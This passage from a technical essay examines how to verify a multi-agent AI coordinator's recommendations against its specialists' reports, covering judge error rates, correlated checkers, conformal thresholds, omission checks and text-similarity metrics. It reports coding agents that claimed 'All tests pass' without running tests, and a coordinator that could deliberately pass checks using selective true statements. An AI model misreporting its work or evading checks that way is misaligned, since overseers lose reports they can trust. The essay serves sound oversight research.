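Rao and Callison-Burch also show that a change of units can cause a false alarm. In their example, the source gives the boiling point of water as 212°F, and the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C. Their own small checker accepted the claim, although its written reasoning included the false statement that 100°C equals 100°F. Ordinary software can convert units as reliably as it repeats calculations.

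The errors that a check misses are often small shifts in meaning. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that experts reviewed 100 claims an automatic verifier had accepted and found five wrong, though none was an outright invention. Two gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another changed a class IIa recommendation, meaning that doctors should consider a treatment, to class I, meaning that the guideline recommends it. Losing that hedge could change what a doctor does.

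A correct number attached to the wrong subject is hard to catch because the number is in the material. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 211 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. Of the 53 unsupported claims, 47 used a number that was in the files but referred to something else there. One paper, for example, reported the baseline's score as that of its new method. A test that only looked for the number accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the text around each claim and the three best-matching entries from the files, still accepted 19 of the 47.

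Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own program, which also compares the words around each number, accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported claims. But it also failed to certify about half of the supported claims, so flagging every uncertified claim would produce many false alarms. Specialists' reports are usually much shorter than these agents' files and contain fewer stray numbers, so the problem should be milder for a coordinator check.

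A check's result can depend heavily on how it treats partial support. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back up clinical claims with exact quotations. For most models, the quotations at least partly supported the vast majority of claims. The share with full support ranged from 33.8 to 79.0 per cent, and a check that accepted partial support would hide most of that difference.

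Joining passages is riskier than judging them separately, but banning it would make a check reject some supported claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* also lists two claims that a judge correctly accepted by joining two passages, each of which supported the claim only in part. In both cases the passages together entail the claim, unlike the passages joined for the claim about the new boxes.

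A judge can also miss claims that are true but absent from the source. This matters especially for coordinators, because they tend to add background knowledge. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), such claims made up 102 of a sample of 150 errors that GPT-4o had missed, probably because they matched what it had learned in training. A judge trained on the same facts would likely pass B's founding date, which is correct but came from the coordinator's training.

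### What the error rates mean for a whole recommendation

Two rates describe a check's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. Suppose both are 0.90 and a recommendation has 40 claims, four of them unsupported. On average, the check flags 3.6 of the four unsupported claims and 3.6 of the 36 supported ones, so half of its flags are wrong even though it classifies 90% of the claims correctly.

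If only 2 per cent of claims are unsupported, the same check produces 0.72 correct flags and 3.92 false alarms per recommendation, so only about 16 per cent of its flags are right. The check is no worse than before, but there are fewer unsupported claims to find. In general, if u is the share of claims that are unsupported:

> share of flags that are right = u × sensitivity ÷ (u × sensitivity + (1 − u) × (1 − specificity))

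The table applies this to 40 claims. The third row uses the rates that Do Rosario and Atef measured for GPT-6 Astra.

| Unsupported claims | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 16% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 91% |

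Astra's figures come from a difficult benchmark with some faulty labels, so Astra may well do better on a coordinator's simpler claims. The last row shows how much specificity matters when most claims are sound.

With 36 supported claims, a specificity of 0.90 and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.90³⁶, or about 98 per cent. The check would therefore flag almost every recommendation, including those with nothing wrong. It would need a specificity of about 0.981 to bring the chance of a false alarm below half.

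A pass is much more informative than a flag. In the example with four unsupported claims, the check passes 32.8 claims on average, of which 0.4, or about 1.2 per cent, are unsupported. Before the check, 10 per cent of all claims were unsupported.

False alarms also distort the unsupported rate. The check would report 18 per cent where the true rate is 10, and 11.6 per cent where it is 2. A developer who knows the check's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this:

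> true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction works only if those two figures hold for the coordinator being measured. Godbole and Jia found that checkers' errors differed greatly between datasets. On one set of experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo passed 68 per cent of the supported claims and caught 53 per cent of the unsupported ones, while a version of MiniCheck with the same balanced accuracy had nearly the reverse rates. Goo and colleagues ran their five checkers on the same AI-written answers and got unsupported rates from about 3 to 18 per cent. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without the checker's name and error rates.

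### When errors are correlated

The 98 per cent figure assumes that the check's errors are independent, which they often aren't. If one specialist writes in an unusual format, for example, the check may misjudge every claim that depends on that report. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters. Suppose the 36 supported claims fall into six groups of six, and the check gets each group either all right or all wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm drops to 47 per cent, but when one occurs there are at least six.

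Misses are more dangerous when they cluster. If errors are independent, the check would miss all four unsupported claims in about one recommendation in 10,000. If all four claims depend on the same misread report, the check could miss them all in one recommendation in ten, and the reader would see no warning.

Correlation also limits the benefit of a second checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of such claims, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

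> both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent would both miss only 1 per cent if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both miss 4.2 per cent.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of k judges with average correlation φ has k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) effectively independent votes, which gives 2.18 for this panel. At that correlation, adding judges can't raise the number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on all three datasets Kohli tried.

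Those datasets probably make the judges look worse than they are. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among people, and counted the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct. On the most disputed items, a judge marked wrong may have read the item as the minority did.

Disagreement between judges can still be useful. In the cardiology study, a second judge disputed 11 of the accepted claims that the experts reviewed, and three of those were wrong, compared with two of 89 chosen at random. The numbers are small, but a person with limited time should probably look first at claims on which the judges differ. The time this takes depends on the judges. Goo and colleagues compared three checkers on 300 cited sentences, and any two of them disagreed about most of the sentences that either had flagged.

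### A judge from the coordinator's own family

A model that checks its own recommendation may miss its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Models judged wrong answers, some their own and some from other models, without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', even after adjustments for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were. The cause could be shared blind spots or a preference for a familiar style.

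This is good evidence against using the identical model as the judge, at least for that kind of task. The evidence against using a different model from the same company is weaker. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of checkers built from 15 open models in five families. Each checker was a simple classifier that read one model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted was similar, at 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. With the other type, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent for pairs from the same family.

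Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so which two models are paired matters far more than whether they share a family. However, the models in this experiment judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

Models from different companies also share many mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Errors were more correlated among larger and more accurate models. If two judges are equally accurate, it therefore makes sense to choose the one from a different family, but it's rarely worth accepting a weaker judge to get one.

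The best way to find out how often a judge is wrong in a particular system is to test it on errors that the system's coordinator actually makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a judge can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones its coordinator tends to make. Testing on planted errors, or on those of an older coordinator, can therefore make a check look better than it is. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as writers with 15 as judges and found that weak writers made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, which judges rejected easily. Stronger writers made fewer of these errors, so a developer who upgrades the coordinator should test the judge again.

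### Faulty and ambiguous labels

All these error rates depend on human labels, which can be wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* looked for bad labels among 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Four models judged each item. The researchers then inspected 344 items on which at least one model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that passed a further automatic review. They found that 117 labels (6.7 per cent of all the items) were wrong and another 159 items (9.1 per cent) were ambiguous. Two people read each inspected item, and they initially agreed on only 52.4 per cent of them. These were the hardest items, but the students who labelled sentences for Hirsch and colleagues also disagreed fairly often.

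Some of the ambiguity comes from differences in what readers know. In one example, a reader must know that the "Red Devils" and "United" are both Manchester United to judge whether a document supports a claim. Other cases are ambiguous because of precision, such as whether "1000" is an acceptable way to report 1000.3, or because of vague words or incomplete context. The same ambiguities arise in a coordinator's claims, so a developer should write down how to resolve them before anyone labels a test set.

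If 6.7 per cent of the labels are wrong, even a checker that makes no mistakes will score only about 93 per cent. Wrong labels can also change how checkers rank. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models.

The clean-up mostly affected claims labelled as unsupported, which fell from 869 to 693, while those labelled as supported rose from 872 to 897. Some of the verdicts that benchmarks count as misses by checkers are therefore probably correct. The researchers warn that their figures don't apply to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the items first. Their method also can't find a wrong label that all four models agreed with.

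### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Many matchers return a score between 0 and 1, and the check flags every claim that scores at or below some threshold. Goo and colleagues choose the threshold so that the check catches a set share of unsupported claims, such as 90 per cent. Their method is a form of conformal prediction, which turns past scores into a statistical guarantee:

1. People label claims until they have found n unsupported ones.
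2. The matcher scores those n claims, and the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The threshold is the k-th score in the list, where k is 0.90 × (n + 1), rounded up.

With 99 unsupported claims, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new unsupported claim is of the same kind as those 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order. The check flags scores at or below the threshold, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of flagging such a claim.

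The guarantee holds even with a poor matcher, but a poor matcher raises more false alarms. In tests by Goo and colleagues, a threshold based on only 25 unsupported claims caught 92 per cent of such claims on average. The guaranteed rate is an average over possible sets of labelled claims, so an unlucky set can give a lower one.

To find even 25 unsupported claims, people have to label about 250 claims if 10 per cent are unsupported, and about 1,250 if 2 per cent are. Goo and colleagues suggest labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in question. However, a sample of only flagged citations leaves out the unsupported claims that the check misses, so sampling from all of the coordinator's claims is safer.

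The main assumption is that future unsupported claims resemble the labelled ones. More exactly, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Goo and colleagues show how far the catch rate can fall when this assumption fails. They set a threshold to catch 90 per cent of unsupported claims, using claims paired with unrelated passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject. On harder cases, where the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim, the same threshold caught only 37 per cent. Resetting it on the hard cases restored the 90 per cent catch rate, but the check would then flag about 46 per cent of all citations in ordinary use. The hard cases were deliberately difficult, so a real coordinator's errors probably fall between the easy and hard cases in difficulty.

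A different guarantee limits the share of bad claims among those that the check accepts. *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a method in which several agents assess a claim, and disagreement among them lowers its score. A procedure called Learn-Then-Test then tries thresholds on labelled data and keeps those that a statistical test shows to be within a chosen risk limit. With a limit of 2 per cent, the method had a recall of 71.7 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent for simpler methods. If a check on 36 supported claims had the same recall, it would leave about 10 for a person to review instead of 19.

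Lowering the score when agents disagree doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. The threshold can still account for such mistakes, but only if they are about as common in the labelled data as they will be in future claims.

Verifying a low error rate also takes a fair amount of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 2 per cent of the claims accepted at a threshold fixed in advance are wrong, a developer needs at least 149 accepted claims with no errors. The claims should come from many recommendations, as they should when measuring a coordinator's error rate.

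Even a valid guarantee applies only to the average error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a threshold can meet its error limit overall but far exceed it in a smaller group, and that the method does not reveal this. If nine in ten accepted claims are about prices and 1 per cent of those are wrong, while the rest are about contracts and 11 per cent of those are wrong, the overall error rate is still 2 per cent. A developer who cares most about contract claims needs a separate threshold for them, with its own labelled data.

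The share of unsupported claims among those accepted can also exceed its limit when the coordinator changes, even if the check works as well as before. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, about 1.2 per cent of accepted claims are unsupported when 10 per cent of the coordinator's claims are. If a new model raises the coordinator's rate to 30 per cent, the share among accepted claims rises to about 4.5 per cent, more than twice the 2 per cent limit.

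## What can be wrong with a recommendation whose every claim is traceable?

Suppose the check makes no mistakes and the coordinator deletes every claim the check flags. In the software purchase, the recommendation would then read: "Buy the software. It costs $1.2 million over three years, an average of $400,000 a year, and liability is capped at one year's fees." Every claim traces to a report, so the unsupported rate falls from 50 per cent to zero. But the company doesn't know that Security found two flaws, that the vendor supplied no penetration-test result, or that the contract lacks a data-processing addendum.

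The check starts from the claims in the recommendation, so it can't reveal errors that were already in a report, findings that the recommendation leaves out, or advice that doesn't follow from the claims.

### False findings, faithfully repeated

The check passes a false finding if the coordinator copies it accurately, as with the misread price of B's boxes. Specialists can also misreport their own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages to developers with logs of what the agents had done. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log showed that it had only searched through the test files and hadn't run any tests. Another reported opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that wasn't in its log. If a coordinator repeated either claim, the claim would be traceable to the agent's report.

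The further the work had departed from the agent's original plan, the more the sequence of steps in these reports also tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55).

One remedy is to check each report against the specialist's tool results in the same way, but this is also difficult. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model to match claims to logs. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66, while a human reader accepted only 36.

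A false finding may also do no harm at first. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided the facts of medical cases and disasters among several agents, and planted false evidence in one agent's material and in the notes they all shared. Averaged over seven models, the groups answered 64.7 per cent of the questions correctly, but they scored only 43.1 per cent on reconstructing the facts of the case and identified the misled agent 14.3 per cent of the time. Many correct answers didn't depend on the planted facts, which appeared in 14 to 19 per cent of the explanations for correct answers and 61 to 72 per cent of those for wrong ones.

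The researchers then took 100 medical cases in which the answer was right but false information remained in the record, and asked for a broader treatment plan. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one written from the correct facts. Some of these inconsistencies could be ordinary variation between two plans, but a coordinator that reuses old reports can still make a new false claim that is fully traceable to its source.

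### Missing findings and dissent

The check can't detect a finding that the coordinator leaves out, because it tests only the claims in the recommendation. It also misses most dissent, since it finds a dissenting report only if the recommendation makes a claim that the report contradicts. Suppose two specialists consider firm B reliable and a third warns that B has only one factory. The claim "Two specialists consider B reliable" is supported and the warning doesn't contradict it, so the check passes the claim without revealing the warning.

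### True findings, false impression

A coordinator can also arrange true findings so that readers draw a false conclusion. "The retailer changed its boxes in April. Complaints fell in May" contains no causal claim, but many readers will infer one. "Security found no high-severity flaws" follows from Security's report if the report lists every flaw, but it sounds as if Security found no flaws at all.

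Leaving out context has a similar effect. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into single facts, divided the facts among agents and had the agents discuss each case for three rounds. After each round, GPT-5 judged whether the original facts that at least one agent still mentioned gave a misleading picture of the case. It judged the picture misleading in about a third of cases after the first round, and in 64.5 per cent of the dilemmas and 58.4 per cent of the news stories after the third, although every remaining fact was true. These rates depend on one model's judgement of what is misleading, but the increase is large.

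A developer could catch some of these cases by giving a model only the recommendation, asking what a reader would conclude from it, and checking those conclusions against the reports as if the coordinator had written them. "The new boxes reduced complaints" would then count as an unsupported claim. This check would add false alarms, because the model may list conclusions that few readers would draw.

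### Advice that doesn't follow from its reasons

The extractor replaces advice with its reasons, so the check never tests whether the advice follows from them. In the shortened software recommendation, both stated reasons are supported, but neither favors buying. One is the cost. The other is a cap on what the company could recover from the vendor if something went wrong, which is, if anything, a reason for caution.

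Even good reasons don't justify a recommendation without a premise about what the user wants. "Buy the software" might follow if the company accepts vendors that haven't supplied a penetration test result, but no specialist can report that on the company's behalf. A coordinator can state the premise by writing "Buy the software if you are willing to do without a penetration test", so that the user can reject it without first having to notice that it was missing.

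Several specialists can also back the same advice for reasons that can't all be right. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which three specialists chose the same answer but applied incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The coordinating agent called the differences variations in terminology. Counting these as three reports in favour would greatly overstate the support for that answer.

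### Circular support

A claim can be traced to a specialist's report that only repeats what the coordinator told the specialist. Suppose the coordinator writes to the contracts specialist, "There is no exit fee, so just summarise the other terms." The specialist can't open the annex, so it accepts this and reports that there is no exit fee. The check then marks the coordinator's claim as supported.

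To detect this, the check needs the messages that the coordinator sent as well as the reports that came back. A passage in a specialist's report shouldn't count as support if it repeats the coordinator's message and nothing in the specialist's own tool results supports it. The same applies when one specialist repeats another's report, because two reports with one origin are a single piece of evidence.

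### Deliberate evasion

All of these problems can arise by accident, but a coordinator with its own aim could also cause them on purpose. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) found that true fragments of evidence could lead models from 14 families to false conclusions. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a coordinator is acting in good faith. It is even weaker evidence if developers train the coordinator to pass, because that training would reward selective truth as much as honest reporting.

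### Ten failures in medical teams

Zhu and colleagues measured many of these problems in systems that imitate a meeting of doctors. They first read logs of such meetings and sorted the failures they found into ten types. They then used an auditing model, Gemini 3 Flash, to look for each type while the agents worked. The audit, called MedAgentAudit, covered 14,400 cases from six systems. The systems answered three sets of medical questions in text and three that included medical images, using four models for each kind.

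The table gives the share of cases in which the auditor found each failure.

| Failure | Share of cases | Would tracing claims to reports reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent states an observation that the case material doesn't support | 16.63% | No, if the observation is in a specialist's report |
| An agent ignores a required input, such as an image | 4.59% | No |
| The system picks specialists unsuited to the case | 22.71% | No |
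| A specialist gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% | No |
| Agents repeat their initial views | 98.42% | No, and the repetition can look like extra support |
| Agents leave a conflict unresolved | 9.33% | Only if the recommendation takes a side |
| The group suppresses a correct minority view | 5.11% | Only if a claim contradicts the minority's report |
| The final writer relies on a specialist's title instead of the evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% | Only if another report contradicts the claim |
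| The final writer merges incompatible reasons | 5.48% | Only if the recommendation repeats the reasons |
| The system changes its position between rounds on the same facts | 18.53% | No, unless someone compares the rounds |

The figure for unsuitable specialists covers only systems that choose their own specialists, and the figure for changes of position covers only cases with several rounds to compare.

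An unsupported observation can spread from one agent to the others. In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and the group unanimously settled on a wrong answer. Someone checking the group's claims against the agents' reports would find the clamp in several of them, and would notice the mistake only by looking at the image.

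Authority bias is harder to judge, because relying on a radiologist to read a scan is often sensible. The auditor counted it only when the final writer relied on an agent's role instead of looking at the evidence. In one case, two specialists kept answer A for a pelvic scan, but the final writer chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. A check would flag a claim based on the reading behind B if the other two reports contradicted it, but it might not if those reports gave only a letter and no findings.

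The rate of authority bias rose from 35.30 per cent in the first round of synthesis to 68.75 per cent in the third. Several of these systems start another round only if the agents still disagree, so the third round contains the most disputed cases. This may explain much of the rise, so longer discussion doesn't necessarily make the bias worse. The same caution applies to the suppression of minority views, which rose from under 4 per cent in the first round to between 17 and 19 per cent in later ones.

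The 98.42 per cent figure for repeated views is so high that it hardly separates good discussions from bad ones, and repeating a correct view does no harm in itself. But repetition is relevant to circular support, because in two of the six systems the specialists review a summary that the coordinating agent wrote, and a review that agrees may add nothing to the summary. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how often a repeated view started with the coordinating agent.

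The reliability of these rates depends on the auditor. Three medical experts labelled 400 cases, and against their majority verdicts the auditor had an average sensitivity of 0.965 and an average specificity of 0.808. It missed six failures and raised 48 false alarms. However, Zhu and colleagues chose the cases by the auditor's verdicts, with 20 positive and 20 negative cases for each type of failure. Most of the failures are much rarer than that in ordinary use, so the sensitivity and specificity would both be different there.

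In the sample, 24 per cent of the positive verdicts and 3 per cent of the negative ones were wrong. If the same shares hold for suppressed minority views, which the auditor reported in 5.11 per cent of cases, it correctly reported one in about 3.9 per cent of all cases and missed one in another 2.8 per cent. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.58 and a specificity of about 0.99. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six misses, but the auditor probably overlooks far more of the rare failures than 0.965 suggests.

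The systems also differ from a coordinator that divides up a task. The agents answered multiple-choice questions, mostly saw the same case material and had no search tools. The ten types are useful to look for in other systems, but the percentages may not apply there.

### The reverse check

To find omissions, the check has to run in the other direction. It extracts findings from the reports and looks for each one in the recommendation:

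```
F = every finding in the specialists' reports

for each finding f in F:
    if the recommendation entails f:
        f is conveyed
    else if f entails a more general claim in the recommendation:
        f is conveyed in general terms
    else:
        f is missing
```

The methods for extraction and matching are the same as before, with the texts swapped. Coverage is then:

> coverage = findings conveyed ÷ all findings

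The specialists in the software purchase reported six findings, counting each flaw separately.

| Finding | Specialist | Conveyed? |
|---|---|---|
| The software costs $1.2 million over three years. | Finance | Yes |
| Liability is capped at 12 months' fees. | Legal | Yes |
| The contract lacks a data-processing addendum. | Legal | No |
| The software has a first medium-severity flaw. | Security | No |
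| The software has a second medium-severity flaw. | Security | No |
| The vendor supplied no penetration-test result. | Security | No |

Coverage is 2/6, or 33 per cent. The shortened recommendation has the same coverage as the original because deleting unsupported claims doesn't restore missing findings. Like the unsupported rate, coverage depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. If the two flaws counted as one finding, coverage would be 2/5, or 40 per cent.

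The middle verdict, "conveyed in general terms", exists because coordinators condense reports. "Security found some flaws" follows from Security's report but omits the number and severity of the flaws. A strict check would count both findings as missing, and a lenient one would count them as conveyed. Neither is quite right, so it makes sense to count such findings separately and let a person decide whether the lost detail matters.

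*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) shows what can happen without such a verdict. It describes software that extracted 17,752 "insights" from 152 documents on industrial policy, sorted them into themes and wrote a summary of each theme. A language model then looked for each insight in the summary of its theme. In each of five passes, it marked between 14,008 and 15,657 insights as missing.

Morrissey had made the prompt strict because false alarms seemed preferable to undetected omissions. Morrissey suspects that many of the "missing" insights had been absorbed into more general sentences. The software also rewrote the summaries from scratch on every pass, so earlier repairs didn't carry over. Nobody labelled a sample of the alarms, so it's unclear how many were false, but a list of 14,000 is of little use to a human reader either way.

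While the software was automatically putting the missing insights back, about a third of the citations disappeared from the text, and Morrissey had to add a separate step to restore them. The finished document ran to tens of thousands of words. That may suit a reference work, but a recommendation has to be short enough for someone to act on.

### How much do agents leave out?

The largest figure for omission, and the least alarming, comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who measured the share of an agent's logged actions that its final message didn't refer to. The mean over 5,115 coding sessions was 90.6%.

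Most of this omission is ordinary brevity. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Even if each claim referred to a different action, the message would leave out 55 of the 59, or 93 per cent. Many are steps like opening a file, which a developer has no reason to read about. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so the overall rate is nearly useless as a warning sign.

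A better measure counts only what a good report should contain. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate 74 kinds of simulated cyberattack on a company. An answer key listed the conclusions a competent investigator should reach, and a model judged how many appeared in the final report. In one arrangement, a coordinator with no tools of its own assigned work to specialists in areas such as email, identity and cloud services, then combined their reports.

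| Model | Expected findings in the report, single agent | Expected findings in the report, coordinator and specialists | Attack events found by the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

When Gemini worked with specialists, the share of attack events it came across fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but the share of expected findings in its report fell from 0.82 to 0.37. Much of the loss therefore probably happened in the writing, either in the specialists' reports or in the coordinator's. Comparing the coordinator's report with the specialists' reports, rather than with an answer key, would show where.

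The same Gemini reports listed 94 per cent of the attackers' addresses, domains and similar traces. The system therefore left out either very little or most of what mattered, depending on what counts as a finding. The prompt also included an instruction to put critical evidence ahead of a full list of steps, so some of the omissions were deliberate and reasonable.

Facts can also be lost before the coordinator starts writing, if the specialists talk to each other. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, a model had marked the facts critical to each case. After three rounds of discussion, between 21.7 and 72.4 per cent of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model, the type of case and who could read whose messages. The agents' opinions converged over the same rounds.

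The discussion itself seems to cause most of this loss. On news stories, groups running on GPT-4.1 lost 67.8 per cent of the critical facts when every agent read every other agent's messages, but only 19.2 per cent over three rounds without interaction. The facts that survived were more abstract than those that disappeared.

A group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 per cent of the critical facts about news stories, while a group of three GPT versions kept 35.7 per cent. Most of the mixed group's advantage probably came from including models that drop fewer facts, rather than from the mixing itself. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4.1, Gemini or Qwen kept 32, 65 and 72 per cent respectively, and their average of 56 per cent is only slightly below the mixed group's result.

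Lost facts matter less if the system stores every report as the specialist first wrote it. A reverse check against those original reports would find the lost facts, while one against the agents' final messages would show high coverage because it would count only the facts that remained.

### Weighting the findings

Plain coverage counts all findings equally, so it can be badly misleading. Suppose Security had also listed 94 routine tests that found nothing, bringing the total to 100 findings. A recommendation that conveyed only the six original findings would score 6 per cent. One that listed every routine test, the cost and the liability cap, but omitted the flaws, the addendum and the missing test result, would score 96 per cent.

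Weights correct this:

> weighted coverage = total weight of the conveyed findings ÷ total weight of all findings

If the routine tests have zero weight and the other findings have equal weight, the first recommendation scores 100 per cent and the second 33 per cent. But a recommendation can still score well under weighting if it includes several moderate findings and omits a grave one. It is safer to list every missing critical finding separately, whatever the overall score, and to use weighted coverage only to compare coordinators or track one over time.

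*The Deliberative Illusion* defines a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understands the issue, which trade-offs they consider or what they decide. That definition would work here too. Human annotators matched the model's labels about 77 per cent of the time and agreed only moderately with one another (0.541), so a developer should expect some disputes over which facts are critical. A third level for doubtful findings would keep those findings from being lost.

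The coordinator shouldn't set the weights, because it could then excuse its own omissions. Specialists can mark their critical findings as they write, before any recommendation exists. But a specialist usually sees only part of the task and may overrate its own subject, so someone who knows what the user asked for should review the marks. A specialist's disagreement with the main advice deserves a high weight by default. Zhu and colleagues counted a minority view as suppressed only if it was correct, so their results don't show how often dissenters are right. Even so, a coordinator can report a dissent without adopting it.

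Another way to find the critical omissions is to have a model read the recommendation, reread it with one missing finding added, and judge whether the advice should change. Adding "The vendor supplied no penetration-test result" might change "Buy the software" to "Buy the software once the vendor has supplied a test result", while adding a routine test would not change the advice.

It's better to add missing findings to the recommendation one at a time than to remove them one at a time from the full set of reports. If either of two flaws would be enough to change the advice, removing just one would change nothing, so both would look trivial. Adding findings one at a time can miss two that matter only in combination, but a final test that adds all the missing findings at once would catch that. With six findings in total, the whole procedure takes only a few model calls.

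## What do aggregate metrics catch that claim matching misses, and the reverse?

An aggregate metric gives one score to a whole text, a run or a set of runs. In metric-based detection, a developer measures how that score varies in ordinary use, sets a limit and investigates whatever crosses it. Some of these metrics can reveal when the coordinator's advice conflicts with the specialists' advice, a conflict that claim matching never tests for. But most are poor at finding a single false statement.

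Coverage and the unsupported rate are also aggregate metrics, but they are calculated from verdicts on individual claims, so a reader can trace a bad score back to the claims behind it. Most of the metrics below don't let a reader do this.

### Text similarity

The oldest metrics compare wording. ROUGE, a standard measure for automatic summaries, counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for sequences of N words:

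> ROUGE-N = sequences in the reference that also occur in the text ÷ all sequences in the reference

A variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings. For each word xᵢ in the reference, it finds the most similar word yⱼ in the text, then averages the similarities:

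> BERTScore recall = (1 ÷ number of words in the reference) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

When the specialists' reports are the reference, a short recommendation scores badly just because it is short. Using the recommendation as the reference instead gives the share of its wording that comes from the reports, which is more useful here.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 words in a recommendation occur in the reports, and the coordinator then changes a cost from $1.2 million to $2.1 million. The ROUGE-1 score, calculated with the recommendation as the reference text, falls from 90.0 to 89.9 per cent, which is less than ordinary paraphrasing would change it. Claim matching compares the cost with Finance's report and flags it as contradicted.

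Embedding-based metrics can miss factual errors. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. *FactSim* (2026) found that negation and sentence structure caused both ROUGE-1 and BERTScore to match the wrong statements. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to make every sentence of some summaries inaccurate by changing a few words. ROUGE-L and BERTScore barely fell, while a score designed to measure factual accuracy dropped clearly.

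Microsoft chose a claim-level measure for its Healthcare Agent Orchestrator. In this system, a coordinator directs specialised agents to prepare for tumour boards, which are meetings where doctors decide on cancer treatment. Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, point out that two summaries can state the same facts in different words, or look similar even though one omits a critical detail. Qiu, Schettini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Multi-Agent Systems in Clinical Settings*, add that measures like ROUGE are based on the assumption that there is a single correct text.

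Their measure, TBFact, extracts claims from an agent's text and from a reference text and rates the importance of each. A model then judges whether the other text entails each claim fully, partly or not at all:

> precision = (the agent's claims fully entailed + 0.5 × those partly entailed) ÷ all the agent's claims

> recall = (the reference's claims fully entailed + 0.5 × those partly entailed) ÷ all the reference's claims

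In a test on 71 patients, an agent that summarises medical histories had a recall of 0.84 on the most important claims and conveyed 94 per cent of them at least partly. With half credit for partial matches, these figures imply that only about 74 per cent appeared in full.

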